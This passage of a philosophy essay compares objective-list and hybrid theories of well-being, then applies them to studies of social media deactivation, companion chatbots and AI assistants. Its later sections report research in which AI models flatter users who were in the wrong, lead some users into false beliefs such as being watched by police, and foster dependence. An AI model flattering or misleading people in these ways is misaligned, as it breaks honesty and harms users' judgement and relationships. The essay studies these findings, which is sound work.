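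On this classification, hedonism is a list theory with one item. Fletcher imagines an ascetic who avoids pleasure for fear of corrupting his soul. If the ascetic feels some pleasure anyway, hedonism implies that it is good for him, although he doesn't want it. Fletcher thinks this remains true even if pleasure consists partly in wanting a sensation, since the ascetic might want the sensation and also want to be rid of that desire. Hedonists therefore can't consistently object that list theories count things as good for people who reject them.

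Perfectionists explain why the items on the list are good for us. They hold that a person's good consists in developing and exercising the capacities central to human nature. On this view, friendship is good for us because we are social animals, and knowledge is good for us because we are rational ones. Aristotle's theory is the classic example. Reichlin objects that perfectionists often rely on a disputed metaphysics of human nature, hold up a single ideal for everyone, and prize what only humans have. He thinks a list theorist can avoid these commitments and can allow that some other animals benefit from friendship just as we do.

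### Three lists compared

Fletcher and Reichlin each defend a list of six goods. Lauinger, who is not a list theorist, names six in *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being* that he thinks list theorists are likely to include.

| Candidate | Fletcher | Reichlin | Lauinger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friendship | yes | yes | yes |
| Achievement | yes | yes | yes |
| Pleasure | yes | doubtful | yes |
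| Knowledge | not listed | yes | yes |
| Health | not listed | yes | yes |
| Aesthetic experience | left open | yes | yes |
| Autonomy | left open | yes | not listed |
| Happiness | yes | not listed | not listed |
| Self-respect | yes | not listed | not listed |
| Virtue | yes | no | not listed |

Psychologists have lists too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Martin Seligman's, which consists of positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment.

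The disagreement about knowledge matters most for the writer. Fletcher suggests that when knowledge seems good for someone, the good is really that she has learned something she set out to learn or exercised an intellectual virtue, so listing knowledge as well would count the same good twice. If so, knowing a truth she never looked for does not in itself benefit her. Reichlin doubts that pleasure belongs on the list because it seldom provides lasting satisfaction, and he leaves out virtue because virtuous people are too often unhappy. The second reason is a little odd, since he thinks that goods can benefit people who don't enjoy them.

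To test whether something belongs on the list, Fletcher imagines two people whose lives contain the same goods and then adds it to one of those lives. Suppose two sisters have the same friends, successes and pleasures, but only one knows that the earth goes round the sun. If her life seems better for her than her sister's does for her sister, that is some evidence that knowledge belongs on the list. The evidence is weak, because we may be thinking of the knowledge's uses.

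Fletcher deliberately doesn't rank the goods on his list. He leaves open whether a good life needs some of each or just enough of any one.

### Losing a good without wanting or missing it

Suppose a retired teacher moves to an island to fish alone. He has spent several summers there, so he knows what it is like, and he has thought carefully about what he is giving up. He enjoys the island as much as he would have enjoyed staying in town. After a few years he has no friends left, and he doesn't mind. If his desires would have been about as strong and as well satisfied in town, neither a desire theorist nor a hedonist can say that the move left him worse off. A list theorist can say that it did, because he lost friendship, unless the island has given him enough of something else on the list, such as the achievement of becoming a very good fisherman.

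The earlier theories don't allow for this kind of harm. On those theories, satisfying a desire could be harmful only if the person was mistaken, wanted something else more, or would have enjoyed something else more. The teacher's desire is informed, and he gets what he wanted and enjoys it, but he may still be worse off.

A list theorist can also accept that satisfying some desires has no value in itself, which Heathwood denied in defending the simple theory. Reichlin treats stamp collecting as an achievement but not counting blades of grass, so on this view the grass-counter gains nothing by reaching his total. But list theorists needn't ignore desires. Richard Arneson, who gave up a desire theory for an objective list in the late 1990s, allowed that a list might include success in a person's important aims, with the person herself deciding how important each aim is. On such a list, the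 teacher would benefit from living as he planned to, and we would have to weigh that benefit against his lost friendships. List theorists rarely say how to do this, so their theories often imply that such a person might be worse off but don't settle whether he is.

### Lists of bad things

If the teacher's fishing is bad for him, it is bad only because it takes the place of something good. To say that satisfying a desire is bad in itself, and not merely worthless or bad because of what it displaces, a theorist needs a list of bad things as well as good ones. Philosophers call this part of the subject ill-being. Shelly Kagan argues in *An Introduction to Ill-Being* that one can't simply derive an account of ill-being from the list of goods.

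He takes knowledge as his main example. Ignorance looks like its opposite, but Heathwood (2022) points out in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists* that there are infinitely many truths that even the most learned person will never know. If each unknown truth made a person's life worse, everyone's life would be infinitely bad. The bad thing might instead be false belief, unjustified belief, or only belief that is both. Hedonists have a smaller version of this problem, since nausea and an itch one can't scratch are unpleasant but not painful.

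Kagan distinguishes robust bads, which are bad in their own right, from things that are bad only by comparison with something better. Pain is a robust bad, while having no friends may be bad only because it is worse than having some. A theory needs robust bads to explain how a life can be worse than neutral for the person living it.

Kagan doubts that a frustrated desire is a robust bad, because someone who doesn't get what she wants seems only to miss a benefit. Heathwood replies by imagining two people on a cloudy day, one who wants sunshine and one who doesn't care. Neither benefits from the weather, but the one who wants sunshine seems worse off, so something does seem positively bad for her. Heathwood tentatively concludes that what is bad for her is having something she is averse to, not lacking something she wants.

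In *Objective List Theories and Ill-Being*, Rice argues that false beliefs, unhealthy relationships and failed projects make people worse off only indirectly, by having bad effects, containing bad elements such as pain, or getting in the way of good things. If this is right, many list theorists will have a short list of bads, and few satisfied desires will be bad in themselves.

Cruelty is a more promising candidate. Fletcher's list includes virtue, whose natural opposite is vice, though he doesn't say what belongs on the negative side. If vice is bad for the vicious person, then the terrorist who wants to see children suffer is worse off for seeing it, even if he enjoys it and dies a minute later with none of his other desires frustrated. A list theory can therefore allow a satisfied desire to be bad in itself, but only by including an item that many list theorists reject. Listing vice as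 bad for the vicious person won't persuade anyone who thinks that the terrorist's life is wicked but good for him.

### Wanting little because one has had little

Another argument for objective lists starts from what philosophers call adaptive preferences, desires that have shrunk to fit a person's circumstances. The social theorist Jon Elster compared people with such desires to the fox in the fable, who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox changes his mind without noticing, and he would probably want the grapes again if he could reach them. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less.

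Amartya Sen made the argument about poverty and oppression. In a passage quoted in *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026), he describes destitute people who hope only to survive, domestic servants who work round the clock and want a few hours' rest, and housewives who struggle for a little individuality. They may all have "learned to keep their desires in line with their respective predicaments". If well-being is getting what one wants, a servant who gets her few hours' rest may be doing very well. Martha Nussbaum argued similarly from the lives of poor women in India, some of whom had come to regard violence or hunger as part of a woman's life. She concluded that governments should secure for everyone a list of capabilities, such as being able to live in good health and take part in social life. Her list covers what people should be able to do and is not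 a theory of well-being, but list theorists use the same cases.

A desire theorist can reply by comparing the servant's life with the one she might have had. Suppose her only desire is for rest, with a strength of 4, and it is satisfied, so her well-being is 4. If she had gone to school, she would also have wanted to become a teacher, with a strength of 9, and to run a school of her own, with a strength of 6. She would have achieved the first ambition but not the second, so her total would have been 4 + 9 − 6 = 7. On the simple theory, the lack of schooling harmed her, even though she never wanted any.

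This is a good reply, and people who accuse desire theorists of approving of oppression often overlook it. But it depends on how the servant's ambitions would have turned out. If the strength of her wish to run a school had been 12, her total would have been 4 + 9 − 12 = 1, and the theory would imply that she was better off uneducated. A list theorist can say that the knowledge and the teaching were good for her even if she was bitterly disappointed about the school.

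An informed-desire theorist can reply that the servant would want more if she thought calmly about her life and knew all the facts. Arneson once gave this reply himself, but he came to think it inadequate because injustice might damage someone so deeply that she would keep endorsing her narrow desires however well informed she was. The theory would then imply that a life with very little in it was good for her. This was one of his reasons for turning to an objective list.

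The philosopher Serene Khader, who has written a book on adaptive preferences and women's empowerment, warns against identifying such preferences too readily. Outsiders may see a woman eat last and leave very little for herself, and conclude that she doesn't think she deserves to eat. But she may want food as much as anyone and have decided that angering her husband would be worse than eating less. If so, she is making the best of bad options, and anyone who treats her choice as a sign of low self-worth will misunderstand what she needs. Khader still thinks some preferences are adaptive, and that we need a conception of flourishing, worked out with the people concerned, to recognise them.

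Khader's warning also weakens the argument against desire theories. A woman who is hungry and wants to eat has a frustrated desire, so any desire theorist can say that she is badly off. The argument succeeds only when someone has lost the desire, which Khader argues is rarer than it looks from outside.

### Is the list arbitrary or elitist?

Critics ask why these things are on the list and not others. Fletcher replies that every explanation stops somewhere. Hedonists can't say much about why pleasure alone is good for people, nor can desire theorists say much about why getting what one wants is good. This is fair, but a hedonist leaves only one thing unexplained, whereas Fletcher leaves six, along with their relative importance.

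Reichlin tries to do better. He proposes that the goods on his list are good because they are desirable, and that something is desirable if and only if it meets five conditions:

1. Most people want it most of the time.
2. Most people who have it welcome it, even if they didn't want it beforehand.
3. The satisfaction it gives is lasting.
4. People who have it without noticing its benefit can come to appreciate it.
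5. People miss it badly when they lose it.

The third condition excludes revenge, which many people want but find satisfying only briefly. The fifth helps explain why health is on the list, since people seldom think about their health until they fall ill.

Reichlin's five conditions seem too broad. He argues that health is good in itself because it meets all five. But a comfortable income seems to meet them too, and hardly anyone thinks that money is good for a person in itself. He could add that people must want the thing for its own sake, but then it is less clear that health would qualify.

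It is also unclear what the conditions are supposed to explain. Reichlin insists that people's desires reveal what is good but don't make it good. If so, the fact that most people want friends and miss them is evidence that friendship is good for us, but it doesn't explain why. He adds that friendship suits us because we are social animals, which is roughly what a perfectionist would say. The test may still help someone decide what to put on a list.

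Some critics accuse list theorists of elitism, of looking down on people with simple tastes. Fletcher answers that a list only states what is good for people. It doesn't follow that anyone may force those goods on people who don't want them. That answers the worry about interference, but someone can feel insulted by the judgement alone. A better answer is that whether a theory is elitist depends on what is on its list. Most people can have friends, self-respect and some pleasure. Reichlin adds that nobody needs a Nobel Prize to have enough knowledge, and that a person can flourish while lacking one of the goods almost entirely.

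### Goods that leave a person cold

The most influential objection is that a life might count as good according to a list even though the person living it doesn't care about anything in it. Railton wrote that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that a person's good might fail to engage him. Philosophers call the requirement that it engage him the resonance constraint. Fletcher agrees that this constraint rules out some lists. For example, if a list's only goods were belonging to a certain kind of community and doing a certain kind of work, people who had both would count as well off even if they loathed them.

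He argues that his own list avoids this because every item on it includes some positive attitude. Nobody can be a friend without affection or achieve something without having aimed at it. He takes these attitudes to be part of what the goods are, whereas a desire theorist would say that the attitudes make them good. Reichlin finds this insufficient, because a man who drifts into a friendship may want his friend to be happy without ever having wanted a friend. Reichlin prefers to say that most reasonable people who don't want one of the goods would come to value it once they had it. He admits that a few would not, but holds that it would still be good for them.

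Arneson thought that something could benefit a person even if she had no positive attitude towards it. He imagined that a woman called Samantha had written an excellent poem but thought it worthless because she had unthinkingly accepted a silly theory of poetry. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* explains that he was arguing against Ronald Dworkin's claim that nothing can make a life better in itself unless the person living it endorses it. Dworkin gave the example of a misanthrope who, he thought, gains nothing from other people's love because he sees no value in it. Arneson thought it unreasonable to let a bad argument cancel the value of Samantha's poem. He accepted that she would be even better off if she were proud of it.

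In a second version, Samantha loves someone who loves her in return, but she is a Stoic who believes that such attachments make life worse. She neither endorses the relationship nor wants it, though she gets plenty of satisfaction from other things. Arneson found it implausible that the love is worth nothing to her. Reichlin doubts that the case is possible, since she can't deeply love the other person unless she somehow endorses the relationship.

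Samantha could surely love someone against her principles, as people often do. It is harder to imagine her loving him without wanting to be with him at all. So her case is a strong objection to Dworkin, who requires her to think well of what she has, but a weaker one to the resonance constraint, which requires only that it engage her in some way.

Arneson also suggested why people find such constraints attractive. We usually get less out of things whose value we don't recognise, and it is too easy to conclude that we can't benefit from them at all. His list includes satisfaction, and he holds that no life is good overall without a certain amount of it, so he need not say that a miserable person is flourishing. But the satisfaction can come from anything, so on his theory someone who enjoys crosswords and is indifferent to her marriage, her children and her work could have a very good life.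 Railton found this kind of case intolerable.

Adaptive preferences make it harder to accept the constraint without qualification. If the servant feels nothing at the thought of an education because nobody ever offered her one, her indifference may be part of what has gone wrong in her life. Most plausibly, a good must be able to engage her once she has it, which is close to what Reichlin says about most people.

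### Requiring both value and desire

On a hybrid theory, a person gains nothing from satisfying a worthless desire or from having a good thing she neither wants nor enjoys. The theory seems to avoid the main objections to both desire theories and objective list theories.

Lauinger's version is based on desire. A good such as friendship is part of a person's well-being if and only if she desires it. A particular event benefits her if it is an instance of such a good and satisfies one of her desires, but she need only want the good in general. Someone who wants to experience beauty can therefore benefit from a song she has never heard of. These goods have value apart from anyone's desires, but without desire they aren't good for anyone.

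Lauinger also answers list theorists who appeal to the common saying that something is "good for you whether you like it or not". People usually say this about things that are good as means, such as medicine or hard training, and a patient who doesn't want the medicine still wants to be well.

Kagan (2009), in *Well-being as enjoying the good*, requires enjoyment instead of desire. To be well off, a person must take pleasure in the good things she has, and the pleasure must involve believing that they are good. The two theories differ on the official who works for a settlement with grim determination and no enthusiasm. If the settlement is a real achievement, Lauinger's theory implies that it benefits him because he wanted it, while Kagan's implies that he gains nothing unless he enjoys it.

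List theorists raise what Lauinger calls the missing desires objection to hybrid theories. Suppose a woman doesn't want friends, or doesn't care about her health. A hybrid theorist has to say that friendship or health is no part of her well-being, yet it seems obvious that she would be better off with it. David Brink, who raised a similar objection to informed-desire theories, thinks that an intellectually and emotionally shallow life is bad for a person with normal capacities, even if she would still aspire to such a life after ideal deliberation.

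Lauinger defends hybrid theories against this objection. He argues that hardly anyone lacks the relevant desires. If a man takes the subway to a museum to see paintings and later flies to the mountains to see the scenery, the best explanation of both trips is that he wants to experience beauty. Lauinger thinks desires like this are built into people, though people rarely notice them. A woman who spends her days alone may still want friends but be afraid of getting hurt, or unwilling to change her routines or take time from her work. A depressed student who stays in bed may still want to achieve something but feel dreadful and believe that any effort would be futile. In the few cases where the desire is missing, Lauinger denies that we have good reason to think the person would benefit from the good in question.

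The explanation of the depressed student is convincing, and it would be cruel to conclude from his staying in bed that achievement is no longer good for him. But Lauinger assumes that everyone has these desires, and resolves any doubt in each case in favor of that assumption. It is hard to see how the solitary woman could show that she doesn't want friends. If she has never felt such a desire, telling her that friendship is good for her because she unconsciously wants it may mean as little to her as telling her that it is on a list. The more readily a hybrid theorist finds hidden desires, the less the theory differs from an objective list, and the less it satisfies people who care about resonance.

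*From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* proposes a weaker condition, that something on the list benefits a person unless she would rationally reject it after reflection. Samantha's poem still benefits her, because she rejects it for a silly reason. It is less clear whether friendship benefits the teacher on the island. If he only has to be calm and well informed, he may rationally reject friendship, and the theory comes close to an informed-desire theory. If rejecting something as valuable as friendship can never be rational, the condition excludes nothing.

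Hybrid theorists can say that the teacher is worse off even though he no longer wants friends, because they have to compare his whole life with the one he would have had in town. If he would have gone on wanting and enjoying his friends' company there, that life contains a good that fully meets the hybrid theorist's conditions, and he is worse off without it. If he would have found his friends tiresome, only a list theorist has grounds for saying he is worse off. Most of the stronger kind of harm therefore remains when a resonance constraint is added.

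A hybrid theorist who treats bad things the same way as good ones will find it harder to say that satisfying a desire is bad in itself. Something would then be bad for a person only if it was objectively bad and she was also averse to it or suffered from it. The terrorist is not averse to the children's suffering, so on this theory his success does not harm him, though it does not benefit him either.

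### What lists and hybrids imply for the three requests

On Reichlin's list, the supplement was bad for the woman who ordered it because it damaged her health. Unlike a hedonist, Reichlin can say this even if the damage was painless and never stopped her from doing anything. Fletcher's list doesn't include health, so on his theory such damage wouldn't count against the supplement. Lauinger can agree with Reichlin, because the woman wants to be healthy.

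List theorists can say that the man with the AI companion is worse off. He would have enjoyed his friends' company about as much, so the main difference between the two lives is that only one contains friendship. List theorists therefore don't need to decide how much friendship matters compared with pleasure, as they would if he enjoyed the companion much more than he would have enjoyed his friends. Hybrid theorists can reach the same conclusion, since he would have enjoyed those friendships if he had kept them. Both conclusions depend on the companion not being a friend itself. On Fletcher's account of friendship, it could be one only if it had some affection for him.

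The theories disagree most about the writer. If knowledge is good for her, honesty gives her something that flattery doesn't, and Reichlin, who doubts that pleasure belongs on the list at all, has little to weigh against that benefit. Fletcher's list favors flattery because it includes pleasure and happiness but not knowledge. Finding out how good her novel was would not be an achievement either, since she never set out to learn that. If a list includes both knowledge and pleasure, one has to weigh the truth about one novel against a good deal of pleasure, and no list theorist has said how to do so.

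Hybrid theories also disagree about whether the truth would benefit the novelist. Lauinger would probably say that it would, because she wants knowledge in general, even though she asked only for praise. On Kagan's version it would not, because she wouldn't enjoy it. But the flattery wouldn't benefit her much either if she is delighted at having written a good novel, since she hasn't written one. Neither answer would then do her much good in itself, and the choice would depend on whether honesty led her to write a better book. Rice denies that false belief is bad in itself, but if it is, the flattery also did her some harm by leaving her with one.

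## Studies in which people prefer what measures as worse for them

Unlike the man with the AI companion and the flattered writer, the people in studies are real, so researchers have to measure how well they are doing. Every measure suits some theories of well-being better than others. People's answers about their mood or loneliness matter most to hedonists. Regret and conflict with a person's other aims matter most to desire theorists. Objective-list theorists care whether people have lost friends, come to believe falsehoods or stopped deciding things for themselves, however those people feel about it.

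Researchers have also measured preference in different ways, by recording what people choose, how much money they would accept to give something up, how highly they rate it and whether they say they would use it again.

### Paying people to leave social media

Economists often measure a free product's value to its users by how much money they would accept to go without it. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, compared this measure with how people fared. In a randomized experiment, they paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Those who deactivated spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They reported higher subjective well-being, which usually covers both how people feel and how satisfied they are with their lives. They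 also knew less about the news and held less polarised political views.

A hedonist can conclude that leaving Facebook was good for the participants, insofar as their answers reflect how they felt. A list theorist has to look at the other results. On Reichlin's list, which includes friendship and knowledge, the participants gained some friendship and lost some knowledge. Fletcher's list leaves out knowledge, so by that list leaving was good for them. Holding less polarised views may make someone a better citizen, but it isn't obviously part of how well her life goes for her.

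After the experiment, the people who had left Facebook used it much less and would have accepted less money to give it up again. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the usual measures may therefore overstate what Facebook is worth to its users. An informed-desire theorist can agree, because people who have spent a month without Facebook know better what they would be giving up. But the month may also have changed what they wanted, by breaking a habit or letting some contacts lapse. We can't tell from the lower price which of these happened, and it doesn't imply that Facebook was worth nothing to them.

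*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two further experiments from the weeks before the 2020 election, with 35,000 participants in total (PetaPixel, *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out if Quitting Instagram Makes You Happier*, 2025). Some participants left the platform for six weeks, while a control group left for only the first week. On an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, the longer break improved people's scores by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. An improvement of 0.060 would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile. Because the control group also took a week off, the experiments would miss any lasting benefit of a single week's break. All these experiments took place just before American elections, when people may have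 had more reason than usual to welcome a break.

Other people's use of a platform also affects what it is worth to each user. Suppose a student would want $50 to give up Instagram for a month while her classmates stayed on it, but would pay $20 for everyone, including her, to give it up. The standard measure values Instagram at $50 to her, though some of that money would only compensate her for being left out. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on TikTok and Instagram in which college students had money at stake in their answers. Welfare was positive on the standard measure but negative once the researchers counted the harm to people who don't use the platforms. They also report that large shares of each platform's active users would prefer it not to exist.

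These students' preferences are consistent, even if they may seem to want something that is bad for them. A student whose classmates are on Instagram is better off using it than staying away, so satisfying her desire to use it doesn't harm her. If anything makes her worse off, it is her classmates' use of it. The experiments measure welfare by what people would pay or accept, which presupposes that preferences constitute welfare or are good evidence of it. They show that heavy use of a product doesn't imply that the user is glad it exists, but not whether the students would feel happier without the platforms.

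### Better moods and unchanged months

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

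By the end, participants were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less with other people. Both estimated changes were −0.02, on a scale of 1 to 4 for loneliness and 0 to 5 for socialising. This resembles the case of the man with the AI companion, since a hedonist would welcome the first change and a list theorist might regret the second. But everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the holidays or the time of year could explain both changes, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) also cites the lack of a comparison group without a chatbot as a reason for caution.

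People who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the month, after adjusting for how lonely they were at the start (coefficient 0.03). They also socialised less (−0.05) and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot (0.10). However, participants chose how long to continue after the first five minutes, so someone having a bad month might both feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), also correlational, found no significant direct relationship between session length and loneliness among people who already used companion chatbots.

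In the randomized part of the trial, however, people talked longest to the expressive voice, averaging 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for text. They also ended up slightly less lonely than the people who used text (−0.03) and less dependent (−0.11), so if talking longer shows a preference, they didn't prefer something that measured as worse for them. But both differences are between people who talked for the same length of time. If the expressive voice keeps people talking longer and that makes them lonelier, this comparison leaves out some of the harm.

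In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how much a chatbot behaved as if it wanted to befriend people. They made five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm, by adjusting the internal activity of an openly available model, Llama-3.1-70B. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had personal experiences. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss either emotional and personal topics or British policy debates.

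| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold | Theories to which it matters most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points out of 100 | hedonism |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 points | hedonism |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 points | hedonism |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points | hedonism, desire theories |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points | desire theories |
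| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations | hedonism |
| Social health after a month | +0.04, not clearly different from zero | hedonism, objective lists |

The emotional-health score combines depression, anxiety and general well-being. The confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from −0.05 to 0.05, so the trial is fairly good evidence against a difference as small as the 0.060 in the Facebook experiment, though the two measures aren't the same. The trial compared warm and cold chatbots, so it doesn't show whether using either for a month is better than using neither.

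The warm versions may have done people some good. People felt slightly better after talking to one, although this advantage shrank over the four weeks. A hedonist counts every pleasant moment, including those that don't affect answers to a questionnaire at the end of the month. A hedonist would have to weigh the better moods against the sadness when conversations ended, and might still mildly favour the warm versions.

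The social-health score is less useful for comparing theories because it combines loneliness with social connectedness. The man with the AI companion loses his friends without feeling lonely. If many participants were like him, one part of the score could improve while the other got worse, and the total would hardly change. Fang and colleagues measured loneliness and socialising separately, so we can see whether people feel less lonely while socialising less.

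The topic of conversation mattered more for emotional health than the chatbot's warmth did. In the first session, people who discussed emotional topics rated the chatbot 3.9 points more likeable and 2.6 points more engaging than people who discussed policy did. Yet after a month, their emotional health was slightly worse, by 0.06 standard deviations. Of the randomized comparisons here, this comes closest to showing people drawn to something that is worse for them by a hedonist's measure. But the attraction didn't last. Averaged over the month, people found the two kinds of conversation about equally engaging and the emotional ones less helpful.

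People who had the emotional conversations may have missed a benefit of discussing policy rather than been harmed. Kirk and colleagues also followed 1,506 people who talked to the chatbot only once. Compared with them, people who discussed emotional topics for a month were no worse off, while people who discussed policy had better emotional health. These comparisons are less certain than the other results because the researchers did not randomly assign people to have one conversation or a month of them.

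### Wanting more and regretting it

People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth, partly because they tired of the warm versions and partly because they came to like the cold ones. They also became sadder about conversations ending, more so with the warm versions. After a month with a warm version, people were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, but a single conversation made no clear difference a month later. Moderate warmth had the strongest effects. People liked the warmest version less and were less attached to it.

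Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", as in research on addiction. But these participants consciously felt sad and said they intended to look for more, so a desire theorist can't dismiss their answers the way Heathwood can dismiss the cocaine users' button-pressing.

On the simple desire theory, acquiring a desire for AI companionship is good for someone who goes on to satisfy it and bad for someone whose companion is shut down. The result is harder to interpret on an informed-desire theory. People know the chatbot much better after twenty sessions than after one, so their later attitudes should count for more. But by then they enjoy the warm versions less and want companionship more. They may have learned over the month what they had been missing, or they may simply have become attached.

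Kirk and colleagues also found that 23.0 per cent of all participants came to like the chatbot less while growing sadder about conversations ending, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. Sadness increased in about 68 per cent of people and liking decreased in about 41 per cent, so 28 per cent would show both by chance if the two trends were unrelated. The randomized comparisons are better evidence. They imply that for every 23 people who talk to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more will show this pattern. When people also discuss emotional topics instead of politics, the figure is one in 11.

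None of this shows that people's use of the chatbot conflicted with what they wanted from life as a whole. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of such a conflict. The researchers, some of whom worked at Anthropic, used automated methods to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the company's AI assistant. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation might lead users to form false beliefs, to adopt the AI's moral judgements in place of their own, or to let it make decisions and take actions that ought to reflect their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, the risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

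They define a person's values as lasting principles that guide her across many situations, not passing preferences. For judgements and actions, their measure therefore fits a desire theory that gives priority to a person's deeper aims. Someone who happily lets an AI write all her messages may be getting what she wants at the time, but she still counts as disempowered if the messages don't express what she cares about.

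The researchers found about fifty cases in which users asked Claude to draft a message or coach them on one, typically to a partner, former partner or relative, then sent it and soon regretted it. Their reactions included "It wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition." But regret doesn't always show that someone acted against her values. A woman whose message gets her blocked may regret sending it only for that reason, and would have been happy with the same message if it had worked.

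In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any of the three kinds received a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when a conversation contained signs that the user had actually taken on a judgement or done something that wasn't really her own. These conversations often included expressions of regret.

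So people don't seem to like acting against their own values once they notice they have done it. They give high ratings to conversations that could lead to it, but many of those conversations may have ended well. Each rating also applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. People who later regretted what they had done may never have returned to say so.

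Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program trained to predict which replies people will prefer and used in training assistants. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated up to 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select one. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as the full set, so on these prompts the model neither strongly favoured disempowering replies nor did much to avoid them, although its developers had trained it to be helpful, honest and harmless.

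### Being told one is right

Conversations with signs that Claude had led the user into a false belief received more approval than average, unlike those in which users regretted a message. Sharma and colleagues describe about fifty such cases, including people who became convinced that the police were watching them or that a dead person was alive and stalking them. Most kept their false beliefs. An objective-list theory that includes knowledge implies that they were worse off as soon as they were deceived, however grateful they felt. Some also lost money or ended relationships, which a hedonist or a desire theorist could count against the conversations.

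Flattery is a milder and more common way of misleading people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave eleven AI models 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts whose writers the forum's readers had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

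The researchers then ran two experiments to see how such support affects people. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in a quarrel of this kind and read an AI's reply that either defended or criticised what they had done. In the second, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their past with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified. The table gives the estimated differences, mostly on scales from 1 to 7.

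| Effect of a flattering reply compared with a critical one | Imagined quarrel | Participant's own quarrel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the AI's replies | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version of the AI in the second experiment. They instructed the critical version to treat people's actions as morally unacceptable, so part of the difference may come from people becoming more stubborn or giving in when criticized, rather than from flattery. The ratings have the same problem, since people may have disliked being condemned more than they liked being praised. Each participant used only one version, so no one chose between them, and the preference for flattery is a difference between two groups' ratings.

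It is also unclear what the flattered participants lost. If knowledge is good for people, being wrongly convinced that one was in the right is a loss. Most readers had found the person at fault in the imagined quarrels, but nobody had judged the real ones, and the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous situations, so some of the flattered participants may have been right. Someone less willing to apologise could lose a friend, but the experiment ended long before anyone could see whether that happened. An apology may also be the right thing to do without being good for the person who makes it.

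A desire theorist would want to know whether the participants wanted to make up with the other person. If they did, and flattery made them less likely to try, it may have got in the way of something they wanted more than praise. But flattery might also have weakened that desire, in which case a lost friendship would frustrate them less. The experiment didn't measure how much participants wanted to make up. It didn't measure mood either, so it gives a hedonist little evidence about whether flattery left them worse off.

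Cheng and colleagues came close to testing whether people still prefer flattery once they know about it, which is the test an informed-desire theorist would want. After the experiment, they told all the participants that the AI's attitude was part of the design, not a real assessment of what they had done, but by then they had already collected the ratings. The researchers suspect that people would think less of the flattering AI if they knew what it was doing, much as one stops trusting a friend whose compliments turn out to be insincere. That seems likely, because many participants described the flattering AI as objective or fair. Asking for the ratings again after the explanation would have shown how much of the preference survived. Even then, the result might not apply to the writer who wants her novel praised, because she asked for praise and may know that it isn't an honest opinion.

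The last loss a list theorist would count is independence. Some of the Claude users whom Sharma and colleagues studied asked for instructions throughout the day, including whether to shower or eat first. In about a quarter of the conversations that showed moderate or severe reliance on the AI, the user had nobody else to turn to or had rejected the people who might have helped. Relying on Claude may have replaced their friends and families, or they may have relied on Claude because they had already lost them. We can't tell from records of single conversations which came first. A randomized trial could in principle test this, but participants in the trials by Fang and Kirk talked to a chatbot for only a few minutes a day over four weeks, whereas the man with the AI companion lost his friends over several years of evenings with it.

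## What each theory asks of an AI assistant

The man with the AI companion lost his friends over several years, but an assistant has to decide what to do each evening. Its training may not help much with that decision. Developers train assistants on people's comparisons of replies. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that these people typically judge how well a reply follows instructions or whether it is truthful and harmless, not whether it is good for the user's life as a whole. An assistant meant to make its principal better off needs more information than these judgments provide, and which information it needs depends on the theory of well-being.

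### What the assistant would have to know

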